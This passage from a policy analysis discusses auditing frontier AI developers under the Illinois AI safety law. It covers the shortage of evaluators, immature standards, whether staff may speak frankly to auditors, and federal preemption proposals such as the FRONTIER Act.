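The supply of evaluators is a harder problem. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Illinois needs only a few audits a year because few companies exceed both of its thresholds, but those companies also need evaluators for the EU. A strict reading of the independence rule would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators.

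Subcontracting would help, since a general auditor could hire separate experts in biology, network security and language models. The FRONTIER Act allows for shortages by starting its adequacy reviews a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for clients. This avoids an impossible deadline, but slow licensing would delay the reviews indefinitely.

### Immature standards and box-ticking

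Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but Brundage and colleagues found that standards for auditing frontier AI were still at an early stage and that most assessments were done under private contracts. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer quite differently and both claim to have complied.

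They also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A framework with ten required subjects makes this easy, since the auditor can find a document for each one and note that it exists without examining it further. Illinois's requirement to explain methods publicly offers some protection, because outside experts can criticise a thin audit if the developer leaves that part of the report unredacted.

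Auditors learn much of what works by doing audits, and the first reports will show which terms in the law are too vague, so a state that waits for better standards would delay that learning. The two years between California's first framework duties and Illinois's first audits also give developers time to practise. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the legal duty begins. A trial could help a company fix real weaknesses, but it could also show the company which auditors are least demanding.

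### What employees can tell an outsider

Documents rarely show how people make decisions, so a good auditor depends on staff who speak frankly. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky this may feel. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information.

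The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

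The public accounts do not show who is right. A developer needs rules about secrets, and an employee who ignores them could cause harm. But if staff do not know what they may disclose, they will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

The Illinois Act may not protect safety staff who talk to outside auditors. The version the Senate passed covered safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It did not list outside auditors, although another state law might still protect some of these conversations. Legislators could add auditors to the list, and developers could agree in each audit contract that staff may answer the auditor's questions without a manager present.

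### State rules and federal rules

Levi and colleagues report that developers object to following a different law in every state and that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government fears that too much regulation would slow AI development. Pritzker replied at the signing that Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

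California, New York and Illinois use largely the same definitions and framework requirements, so a company can adapt one set of documents for all three. This reduces the burden of complying with separate state laws. The burden would grow if AB 1 passed and California's assigned evaluators repeated work that an Illinois auditor had just done.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. This would probably displace the core of the Illinois Act, though lawyers could argue about whether "new" covers laws already in force. In return, the largest developers would face a review of whether their safeguards are adequate, which Illinois does not require. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

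That trade looks good for safety if the federal system works, but the bill must pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 or be reintroduced in the next one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would offer less certainty. According to Newsweek, it would block state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and it covered audits, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until mid-2030.

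The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law that overrode the Act could remove that condition too.
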